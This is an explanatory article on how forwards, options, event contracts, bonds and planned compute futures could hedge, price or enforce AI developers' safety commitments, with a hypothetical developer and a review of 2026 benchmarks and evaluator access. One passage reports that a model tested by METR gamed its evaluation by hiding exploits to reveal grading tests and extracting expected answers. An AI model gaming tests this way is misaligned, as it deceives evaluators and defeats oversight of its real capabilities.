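# Financial instruments for hedging, pricing and bonding AI development commitments

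## What the commitments are and how the instruments work

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models, have made public promises, or development commitments, about which tests they will run, which outsiders they will let check their work, and when they will slow down. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks one usually owes no money.

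Financial contracts can do several things that AI companies' promises alone cannot. An airline worried about higher fuel prices can hedge by buying a contract that pays out when prices rise. Traders who disagree about an election can bet on it, and their bets produce a public price. A builder can post a bond and lose it if the building is never built. In principle, people could write all of these contracts on AI development commitments. In practice this is difficult, because a contract needs an outcome that both sides can recognise, and the commitments vary a good deal in whether anyone can tell that a company has kept them.

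### The promises as they stood in December 2026

The oldest pattern is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if they cannot be ready in time. His main example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model passes that "tripwire", the developer may deploy it only where determined users would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had detailed frameworks of this kind. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*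 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called for major developers to adopt if-then commitments promptly, as a bridge until regulation arrived, and for independent scrutiny of those commitments.

A contract on such a commitment would have to define X, which is hard to measure. Testing Karnofsky's example directly would require novices to try to make and release a real weapon, so evaluators use easier substitutes, most often questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails the easier test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but a model that passes may lack it too. Scores can also be too low if testers prompt a model badly, or too high if the model has memorised similar tasks. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. This is a sensible safety rule, but it doesn't give a contract a single threshold for payment.

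Another weakness is that a company can drop a commitment, as Anthropic did. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied a temporary pause in training if the company's models outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute, Anthropic's reason was that some of the old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a company that stops alone may fall behind. Anthropic turned some of the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, kept its existing mitigations, and added regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

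*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself irrevocably. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment. Both readings fit the facts. This is a problem for anyone who would attach money to the pledge, because a penalty for breach is worth little if the company can rewrite the promise first.

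Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps the new layout. The roadmap goals have target dates, and Anthropic itself decides when it has met each goal. For example, it reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed a goal on automated red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) on 6 October, almost three months early.

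In November, nine months after it dropped a promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company put back pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and the company stated no threshold for it.

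A second group of promises concerns access. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company with roughly an employee's access, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 18 September Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who are not owned or governed by any frontier company, who keep full editorial control, and who take no payment that depends on their findings.

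The bargaining that followed was mostly about publication. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow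 redactions, which METR may dispute in public, but it cannot veto METR's findings.

OpenAI's version came a month later and is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside OpenAI for four months under rules that define the scope of its access. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the internal messaging system. OpenAI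 replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

Suppose someone had sold a contract in September that paid out if OpenAI gave evaluators "employee-like access" by the end of the year. Its buyers and sellers would now disagree about whether it should pay out, and both sides would have evidence.

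The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Two law-firm briefings, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), list its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies may still face legal action independent of the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that California has sued OpenAI over incidents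 in which, the state alleges, the company lost control of its systems.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the accord's signers had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well. An outsider could check fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much harder to check whether its controls work.

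### An invented developer

The instruments are easier to follow with a clearer promise than any of these, so suppose a hypothetical developer, Tarn, publishes one. Every quarter, an outside evaluator gives Tarn's newest model 100 research tasks that Tarn has never seen. If the model solves 60 or more, Tarn has fourteen days to stop training any model more capable than that one, and it will not resume for six months.

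The promise names a number, a measurer and a deadline, but a contract on it could still depend on any of several outcomes. The model may cross the threshold. Tarn may then pause, or it may default by continuing to train. Tarn may also pause without the model having crossed the threshold, much as Anthropic did in November. Whoever drafts the contract has to choose among these outcomes, and the choice determines whom the contract protects.

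Tarn, its customers and all the prices below are invented for illustration. Forwards, futures, options and event contracts are ordinary products that trade on many things other than AI commitments.

### Forwards, futures and options

Each of these contracts pays according to an underlying, which is the price, index, measurement or event named in its terms. The example here uses computing power, because Tarn would buy less of it during a pause. It assumes that one hour on one AI chip rents for $3.00.

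A forward is an agreement to trade something later at a price fixed now. Write K for the agreed price and S for the market price on the day the contract ends. The buyer's payoff is

S − K

for each unit. With K at $3.00, a rise to $3.80 gives the buyer $0.80 an hour, and a fall to $2.40 costs the buyer $0.60. The seller's result is the mirror image. On a million chip-hours that is a gain of $800,000 or a loss of $600,000, and no money need change hands at the start.

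An option gives its holder a right without a duty, at a fixed price known as the strike, which K now stands for. A call is the right to buy, and it pays

max(S − K, 0).

At a strike of $3.00 the call pays $0.80 if the price ends at $3.80, and nothing if it ends at $2.40, because the holder lets the right lapse. A put is the right to sell, and it pays

max(K − S, 0),

which comes to $0.60 at a price of $2.40 and nothing at $3.80. The holder pays a premium for this one-sidedness. If each option costs $0.25, the call's owner clears $0.55 in the first case and loses $0.25 in the second.

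Someone who buys a call and sells a put at the same strike receives S − K whatever happens, which is the payoff of a forward. Anthropic's right to revise its scaling policy also resembles an option, because the company could abandon the pause pledge when keeping it grew too costly. It had paid nobody a premium for that right.

A future is a forward in standard form that trades on an exchange. The exchange mainly adds protection against a counterparty who cannot pay. Both sides deposit margin, a sum that covers likely losses. For example, a future on 1,000 chip-hours, worth $3,000, might require margin of $300. If the price per chip-hour falls from $3.00 to $2.90 in a day, the exchange's clearing house moves $100 from the buyer's account to the seller's that evening, and it may require the buyer to top up the account. Over the contract's life, these daily transfers add up to S − K. In this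 arrangement, called clearing, the clearing house becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller, so neither party depends on the other's solvency. A private forward lacks margin and clearing unless the parties arrange them. That matters if the counterparty is Tarn, since a six-month pause could leave Tarn short of cash just when it owes the most.

Settlement determines what a contract pays and transfers the money. The seller may deliver the thing itself, or the parties may exchange only the cash difference. Cash settlement needs an official value for S that neither side can influence, which active markets supply for oil or wheat.

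### Event contracts, hedges and basis risk

Tarn's promise depends on a test and a decision, and neither has a market price. An event contract can still cover them because it pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. For example, contract A pays $1 if Tarn's model crosses the threshold this year, and contract B pays $1 only if the model crosses it and Tarn then pauses on time.

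A hedge is a position that gains value when something else its holder depends on loses value. Suppose a software firm has planned a product around Tarn's next model and would lose $2 million if a pause delayed it. The firm buys two million units of contract B at $0.12 each, for $240,000. If Tarn crosses the threshold and pauses, the contracts pay the firm $2 million, which offsets its loss and leaves it out only the $240,000 it paid for them.

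Basis risk is the risk that a hedge's payout does not match the loss. If the firm bought contract A, it would collect even if Tarn ignored its promise and shipped the model on schedule, and it would have paid extra for that unneeded coverage. Contract B fits better, but if Tarn held back its next model for some other reason, as Anthropic did, the firm would suffer the delay and receive nothing.

Price hedges can also pay out less than the holder loses. A data-centre owner who leases chips to Tarn might buy puts at $3.00 on a million chip-hours. If a pause takes the market price down to $2.40, the puts pay $600,000. But because Tarn is the owner's largest tenant, the owner's rents may fall by $0.90 an hour, which would leave $300,000 uncovered, before counting the premium.

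### Hedging, pricing and bonding

The software firm and the data-centre owner are hedging. They want compensation if an outcome hurts them, and they do not need to change Tarn's behaviour. The purpose of pricing is to produce a useful number through trading. The people who use that number, perhaps a regulator or an insurer, do not need to own anything.

Tarn's two event contracts show what such a number could add. Suppose A trades at $0.30 and B at $0.12. If one reads the prices as probabilities, then

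P(pause, given crossing) = P(crossing and pause) ÷ P(crossing) = 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.40.

Traders think there is a 30% chance that Tarn's commitment will be tested, and a 40% chance that Tarn will keep it if so. No current policy document contains a figure like the second one. That figure deserves some caution, because firms that badly want cover may pay more for B than the odds justify, which would make Tarn look more trustworthy than traders believe it is. If few people trade, one large order can also move the ratio a long way.

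A bond gives the promisor a financial reason to keep its commitment. Tarn might place money with a trustee and forfeit it if the model crosses the threshold and training continues. Customers could hedge and traders could bet without Tarn's consent, but Tarn would post a bond only if it agreed to or a law required it.

The jobs can also reinforce each other. Suppose a pause costs Tarn C, a hedge of its own pays it H when it pauses under the promise, and a default costs it a bond of B. If Tarn looked only at these sums, it would keep its promise when

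C − H < B.

If pausing costs Tarn $500 million (C) and defaulting forfeits a $350 million bond, Tarn does better to keep training. It also does better to keep training with a $200 million hedge and no bond, because pausing would still cost it $300 million and defaulting would cost nothing. With both the hedge and the bond, pausing costs $300 million and defaulting costs $350 million, so Tarn pauses.

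| Who, in the Tarn example | Instrument | When it pays or costs | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Put on the chip-hour price | Pays if rents fall below $3.00 | Hedging |
| Start-up that must rent chips next year | Call, or the buyer's side of a forward | Pays if rents rise above $3.00 | Hedging |
| Software firm waiting for the next model | Event contract B | Pays if Tarn crosses the threshold and pauses | Hedging |
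| Trader who thinks Tarn more reliable than the price implies | Event contract B | Pays on the same event, with no loss to offset | Pricing |
| Tarn | Forfeitable bond | Costs Tarn its deposit if it crosses and trains on | Bonding |
| Insurer exposed to AI accidents | Catastrophe bond, which the insurer sponsors and investors buy | Investors' principal goes to the insurer if a defined disaster occurs | Hedging |

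The last row is the only one unrelated to Tarn's promise, since a disaster may happen whether or not Tarn has kept it.

The evaluator, which is not listed in the table, counts the tasks a model solves. Once contracts like these exist, a great deal of money depends on whether that count is 59 or 60. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories already ask evaluators to refuse any reward that depends on their findings, and Anthropic wants them to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The same reasoning would bar Tarn's evaluator from owning any of the instruments above.

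## Why there is no liquid market for model capability

Tarn's evaluator produces one number a quarter about one company's models. A liquid market in capability would need much more, because strangers would have to be able to trade the same contract quickly and in large amounts without moving its price much. Traders can already bet on narrow proxies, such as which company tops a leaderboard. Nobody has yet built a deep market in model capability itself, and the history of ordinary futures gives several reasons why that would be difficult.

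### What a derivatives market needs

Most new futures contracts fail. *Success and Failure of Agricultural Futures Contracts* (Brorsen and Fofana, 2001) examined why by comparing farm commodities that have futures markets with others that don't. It used experts' ratings where no data existed, such as on how uniform a commodity is or how few firms buy it. An active cash market, in which people buy and sell the commodity itself, was necessary for a futures market, and that variable alone perfectly predicted which commodities had futures.

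Pennings and Leuthold (1999), in *Commodity Futures Contract Viability*, summarise the longer list of conditions that earlier economists set for a successful futures contract: the commodity should be storable and uniform, its price should swing often and widely, supply and demand should be large, and private forward contracts should not already tie up the supply. They consider the list too strict, since contracts that lack some of these attributes have succeeded. Live cattle can't be stored until the price improves, and many experts expected the cattle future that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched in 1964 to fail, but it became the exchange's biggest success. Meeting the whole list isn't enough either. Dutch hog farming met every technical condition, yet only 13% of its farmers used futures to cover their price risk.

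Four requirements still matter for almost any design: interchangeable units, an observable price, many buyers and sellers, and settlement that is hard to dispute.

Wheat can be traded by the bushel because any bushel of a given grade is as good as another, but model capability has no such interchangeable unit. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave the same model 68 unsolved mathematics problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and asked it to prove or disprove them in Lean, a program that checks proofs. It scored 3%. Both tests measure mathematical ability, but ten points of "mathematics" would be a very different asset depending on which test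 the contract named.

The next difficulty is that nobody quotes a price for a point on a benchmark. People pay for AI by subscription, by the volume of text or by the hour of computing time, but those are prices for using a model, and they can fall while models improve. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), expects an exchange that settles a future in cash to use a settlement price that reflects the underlying cash market. The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* also calls for a price series that is "reliable, acceptable, publicly available, and timely", and current rules on foreign stock-index futures, in the copy at CustomsMobile, apply the same tests. A benchmark score may well be public, but evaluators publish it when a model comes out and then perhaps nothing for months. Between releases, a clearing house would have to set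 its daily margin from the contract's own trading, which in a thin market may amount to a few orders.

Gray's *Why Futures Succeed or Fail* (1966) argues that a futures contract must appeal equally to buyers and sellers. Till (2015), in *Case Studies on the Success or Failure of Futures Contracts*, finds that a successful contract needs commercial demand for hedging, a pool of speculators and public policy that is not too hostile. Commercial demand is plausible for model capability. A translation agency loses money if models improve quickly, and a data-centre owner who borrowed to build loses money if progress stalls, so each could hedge by trading with the other. But apparent demand doesn't guarantee trading. In 2010 the Chicago exchange listed a future on distillers' dried grains, an animal feed left over from making ethanol. The market for the feed seemed to be growing and the industry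 had shown interest in hedging, but Bekkerman and Tejeda (2013) report that the contract was almost entirely inactive after four months.

Settlement is the most visible problem, but even if evaluators could measure capability perfectly, traders would still disagree about how to price a contract on it.

### Pricing a contract on something nobody can hold

A forward on a storable asset has an almost mechanical price. Suppose a bar of metal costs $100 today, interest is 5% a year and storage is free. A dealer who agrees to deliver the bar in a year can borrow $100, buy it now and keep it in a vault. A year later the dealer hands it over and repays $105, so the forward price should be $105. If buyers offered $108, dealers would do this repeatedly and make $3 a bar. If the forward price were $102, owners would sell their bars, lend out the $100 and buy the metal back a year later through the forward,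 which also earns $3. With S as today's price, r as the interest rate and c as the cost of storage, the forward price is

F = S × (1 + r) + c.

Option sellers rely on the same idea. Suppose the bar will be worth either $120 or $90 in a month, and ignore interest. A call with a strike of $100 will pay $20 or nothing. The seller collects a premium of $6.67, borrows $60 and buys two-thirds of a bar for $66.67. If the price rises, that holding is worth $80, which repays the loan and covers the $20 the seller owes. If the price falls, the holding is worth $60, which repays the loan exactly. The seller bears no risk, so the call is worth $6.67. A trader who thinks the chance of a rise is 40% and one who thinks it is 60% should both quote that price.

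Now replace the bar with Tarn's next model, which will solve either 80 or 50 of the evaluator's 100 tasks. An invented contract pays $1 for every task above 60, so it too pays $20 or nothing. The seller can't buy two-thirds of a test score. With only cash to hold, the seller can be certain of meeting the obligation only by setting aside the full $20. No-arbitrage reasoning excludes prices that would give somebody a riskless profit, and here it excludes very little:

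0 < price < 20.

Within that range the quote depends on the seller's opinion and appetite for risk. Suppose the seller thinks the chance of a score of 80 is p, sets aside the whole possible payout, and wants an expected return of 15% on the part that the premium doesn't cover. If the premium is P, that part is 20 − P, and the seller needs

P − 20p = 0.15 × (20 − P).

At a 40% chance the premium is about $9.57, and at 60% it is about $13.04. The two traders who agreed to the cent about the metal now differ by about $3.50, and no trade in the underlying will bring their quotes together. The seller who assumes 40% is charging $1.57 more than the average payout of $8. A software firm that will pay at most $9 for cover won't find a seller, even if it agrees with that seller about the odds.

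Carter's *Commodity futures markets* reviews a long-standing theory that commodity hedgers also pay speculators to bear risk. But a speculator in an active market can usually pass the position on within the day. Someone who had sold the Tarn contract could partly offset the risk by buying shares in AI companies, though share prices move for many other reasons.

Futures prices can drift from the price of the underlying asset even when that asset trades. In *Perpetual Futures and Basis Risk*, a preliminary paper on cryptocurrency, Gornall, Rinaldi and Xiao (2025) find that this happens frequently when arbitrageurs are short of capital and speculative demand is volatile. Perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, limit the drift through small, frequent payments between buyers and sellers. Such payments would not work for capability, because measuring the drift requires a current price for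 the asset.

The formula above doesn't fix the price of live cattle futures either, because nobody can store live cattle the way a dealer stores metal. Cattle futures still work because traders can compare their price with the price in an active cattle market when the contract expires, whereas traders in a capability contract would have only an evaluator's report.

### One model, several results

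US exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" (§ 38.200, Core Principle 3, of the federal regulations). Even without manipulation by traders, the two sides of a contract based on recent AI evaluations would have had plenty to dispute.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts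 such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon with them counted as successes and with them excluded.

Suppose an investor had bought a call option that pays $1 million for every hour above 20. The measurements in this example come from METR.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Payout at the estimate | Payout across the interval |
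|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Nothing | Nothing to $20 million |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $51 million | Nothing to $11.4 billion |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Over $250 million | Not calculable |

A careful drafter would settle which row applies by writing METR's usual rule into the contract, and the call would then expire worthless. The buyer could still object, because the interval in that row runs from well below the strike to twice the strike. Evaluators also have to decide which attempts were cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

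OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR reports an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. That may be a reasonable condition for access to an unreleased model, but few traders would accept it in a contract whose payout affected OpenAI.

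The same model has received very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, without any cheating. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each position and controls what it can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) challenged the official harness, reporting far higher scores when OpenAI's own harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% on a Provider Adapter harness with both of OpenAI's features. ARC Prize ran six levels of reasoning effort on each harness, and the twelve scores range from 17.5% to 99.9%.

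A contract that paid if Astra reached 90% would pay on one harness and not on the other. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies, so a drafter could name that one. But a firm that fears competition from users of Astra cares how well Astra works with OpenAI's features switched on, and a contract on the Standard harness would leave it with more basis risk. Press reports would be a poor substitute for a named harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had printed, set Astra's 99.9% on the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

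### Benchmarks that expire before the contract

Suppose someone had written a three-year contract on FrontierMath Tier 4 when Epoch AI, a research institute, launched it in July 2025. The best score was then about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, 量子位 reports, Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated. The contract would have had almost two years left, but the best score could barely change in that time.

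A market price might not have given much warning. In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, put the chance of a FrontierMath Tier 4 score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%, according to *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. Astra scored 97.6% within four months. Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, and the traders had no real money at stake, but a seller who used that figure to price a large contract would have collected very little for the risk.

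The test also changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a second version on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Under Manifold's rule for such changes, its question would settle on an updated set of "comparable difficulty". Somebody would then have to decide whether the difficulty was comparable when every trader knew which answer would pay.

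Small differences in testing could matter just as much. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, citing Epoch, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 88% on the corrected set, while 量子位 gives 90.2%. Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 problems private, so the gap is about one problem, which would decide the outcome of a contract with a 90% threshold. Published scores can also change later. In January 2026 Epoch found faults that affected the scores on two Tier 4 problems, regraded or reran models, and adjusted their results, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A contract that had already paid on the old scores would need a rule for getting the money back.

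Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of benefiting from this access. It solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Still, anyone trading against OpenAI on Tier 4 results would face a company that had many of the answers.

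Coding benchmarks have had similarly short useful lives. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real software projects, because the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Frontier models' scores on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review that combined AI agents with a researcher's final judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a parallel review by five software engineers per task found 249.

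OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. Some of the tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the errors could favour either side of a contract. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of an 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

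Under US rule § 38.253, an exchange must monitor whether the method behind a cash-settled contract remains appropriate and must try in good faith to resolve problems, if necessary by amending the contract's terms. This works for an index that needs occasional changes, but OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted about five months. If a contract replaced its underlying benchmark that often, traders would spend much of their effort guessing the next one.

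### The small number of developers

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, but concentration doesn't by itself prevent a futures market. In 1998 four packing firms slaughtered about 80% of the steers and heifers at federally inspected US plants (CFTC 2000), yet live cattle futures traded actively. The packers, however, bought animals that other people had raised, and those purchases produced cash prices.

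A frontier developer has a lot of control over what a capability contract would measure. It decides when to release a model and whether to train it on problems like those in the test. It also often knows the score first, so it could trade on inside information. If it had sold calls on its own model, it could profit by holding back the release until they expired, and if it had bought calls, it could profit by tuning the model to the benchmark. Other traders would expect this and demand better prices or stay away.

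If an exchange banned developers from trading, it would lose the natural sellers of these calls, since developers tend to earn more when their models do well and could afford to pay out in those years. A wheat market that excluded farmers would have the same problem. Outsiders such as chip makers and AI investors could sell the calls instead, but developers' releases would still determine every payout.

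### Why weather and volatility contracts work

Nobody can own a cold winter, yet people trade contracts on temperature. This is a serious objection to the pricing argument. A common design counts heating degree days. If a day's average temperature is T degrees Fahrenheit, the count for that day is

max(65 − T, 0),

which has the same form as a put. A day at 40 degrees adds 25, and the contract pays a fixed sum for each degree day over a month or a season.

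Sellers of weather contracts can't buy and hold the temperature, so they set prices much as insurers do. They work out what the contract would have paid in past winters, adjust for a warming climate and add a charge for risk. Weather stations have decades of records for this calculation, and neither party can alter the readings. There are hedgers on both sides, because a gas supplier loses money in a warm winter and a hospital with a large heating bill loses money in a cold one. A seller can also spread the risk over many cities, since they don't all have unusual winters at once. Even so, the temperature futures that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced drew little trading in their early years.

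Volatility contracts have a different advantage, which is that dealers can offset much of the risk of selling them. The VIX, the best-known volatility index, uses the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index to estimate how much that index will move over the next 30 days. Nobody can buy the VIX itself, but a dealer who sells volatility can hedge with a suitable portfolio of those options. The dealer is therefore closer to the metal dealer than to the seller of the Tarn contract. Demand is also dependable, since volatility usually jumps when shares fall and investors want protection against that.

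Capability has no traded ingredients of this kind, so its sellers would have to work as sellers of weather contracts do, but with a much weaker record. They could extrapolate from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which METR partly relied on when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other models. But the record covers only a few years, and the tests keep changing. Selling contracts on several developers would also diversify risk less than selling them on several cities, because a new training method can spread through the industry and raise many scores at once.

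Two parties could still write a private contract on capability. They could name an independent evaluator, freeze the test and the harness, and cap the payout at a sum the seller sets aside. The seller would charge for carrying the risk until the contract expires, and the buyer might struggle to find anyone to take it over before then.

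## Futures and options on computing power

Model capability has no market price, but computing power ("compute"), one of its main inputs, does. Developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which cloud companies rent out by the hour. Buyers and sellers can agree on what an hour of a particular Nvidia chip is. They can also expect its rental price to react if frontier developers slow down, because those developers are among the largest customers. Compute is therefore the nearest tradeable proxy for frontier development.

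The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) makes a similar case. It cites the economist Federico Bandi, who argues that the price of compute reflects both the cost of running data centres and the demand for AI. Bandi estimates that the compute installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. The width of that range suggests that outsiders know little about the market.

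### CME's planned contract

CME Group wants to list two compute futures on its New York Mercantile Exchange. One follows the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip and the other that of the newer B200. Both are awaiting approval.

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each contract at 730 GPU-hours, equal to one chip running for an average month (8,760 hours in a year, divided by 12). Traders quote the price in dollars and cents per GPU-hour, so a move of one cent changes a contract's value by $7.30. At the $3.00 an hour assumed in the earlier examples, one contract is worth $2,190. CME plans to list contracts for 36 consecutive months, which would let a company fix a price almost three years ahead. Trading in each contract stops on the last business day of its month.

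The contracts settle in cash, so nobody delivers any chips. The CFTC expects most early compute derivatives to work this way, because delivering computing capacity through an exchange would be difficult.

The settlement price comes from Silicon Data, a start-up that publishes daily rental indices. According to CME Group's product page, *Compute Futures*, the two indices measure on-demand rents at "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They exclude the hyperscalers, the giant general-purpose clouds such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. On-demand customers pay the going hourly rate without reserving capacity in advance.

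In the announcement by CME Group (2026), Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said that two companies buying exactly the same GPU capacity could pay "wildly different prices". She meant this as an argument for a public benchmark, and it is a fair one. But it also means that many companies pay something other than the benchmark price, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to hedge.

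### The delay, and what trades now

CME planned to start trading its computing power contracts on 5 October 2026. The CFTC published its request for comment on 21 August and gave the public 60 days to reply. The request creates no new rules or obligations by itself, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026). But the CFTC was also reviewing CME's contracts, and on 21 September it told CME that they raised "novel or complex" issues. It extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

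By the end of October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). In November it delayed the contracts again, by at least 60 days, according to *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 that cites the Financial Times. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that the CFTC planned more meetings with the firms that compile the indices and did not want Wall Street to hurry it into a launch. The review now runs until 8 January 2027. In early December CME was still advertising a launch "later this year" on its product page, but that looks unlikely.

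Compute futures were listed first in Europe, where a Cyprus trading venue run by PM MTF Ltd introduced four quarterly contracts on 3 December, covering the H100, H200, B200 and B300. They settle in cash against indices from a start-up called Compute Desk, and only professional traders admitted as members of the venue can trade them. *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), from the company that supplies the venue's technology, describes the contracts. The indices estimate the US rental rate for one year of reserved capacity from verified transactions and prices that neoclouds publish. The contracts are open for trading, but the launch announcements gave no trading volumes.

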